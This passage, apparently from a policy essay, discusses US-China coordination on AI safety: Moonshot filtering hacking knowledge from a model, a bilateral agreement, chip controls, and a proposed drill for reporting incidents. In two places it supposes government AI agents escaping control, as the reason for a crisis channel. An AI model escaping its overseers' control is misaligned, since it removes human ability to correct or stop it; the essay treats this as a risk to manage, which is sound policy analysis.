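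The small effect fits the earlier point that general programming skill carries over to hacking. Moonshot also published the weights in November, so a user with suitable data could try to train the missing knowledge back in.

Even so, a Chinese company accepted a lower score for safety and reported how much the score fell. American officials who consider Chinese models dangerous, as Bessent does, could ask other developers to do the same. American companies could exchange results with Moonshot on how well such filtering works without revealing model weights or the dangerous material.

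### How much the agreement shows

The two governments agreed to talk despite their rivalry, so competition does not rule out all coordination. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the American rule on renting chips, which took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, but Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). By contrast, China had cancelled several military dialogues after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

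The agreement is much weaker evidence that the two countries could slow down together. Neither gains from a war over an accident, so a government whose AI agents have escaped has good reason to tell the truth even if no treaty requires it. But a limit on training would tempt each side to continue while the other stops, as in the race models. Kyle Chan of Brookings considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

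Chan also thinks Trump feels free to approve talks because he is confident of the American lead. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, similarly concludes that Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its advantage. If they are right, supporters of chip controls can fairly claim that a lead makes cooperation easier for the United States. But cooperation that depends on American confidence could end if China catches up.

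As far as the public knows, neither government has so far given up a capability, shared a damaging test result or reported an incident that the other had missed. Talks can still prevent an accidental war without such steps, provided that somebody answers when the other side calls. The existing military hotline failed this way in 2023, even though the equipment and the agreement were both in place.

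The two countries could test whether the new channel is better by rehearsing an incident. An American official could report an imaginary escaped AI agent at 3 a.m. Beijing time and measure how long the report took to reach someone with the authority to hold back a response. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December and could order such an exercise without settling anything about chips.
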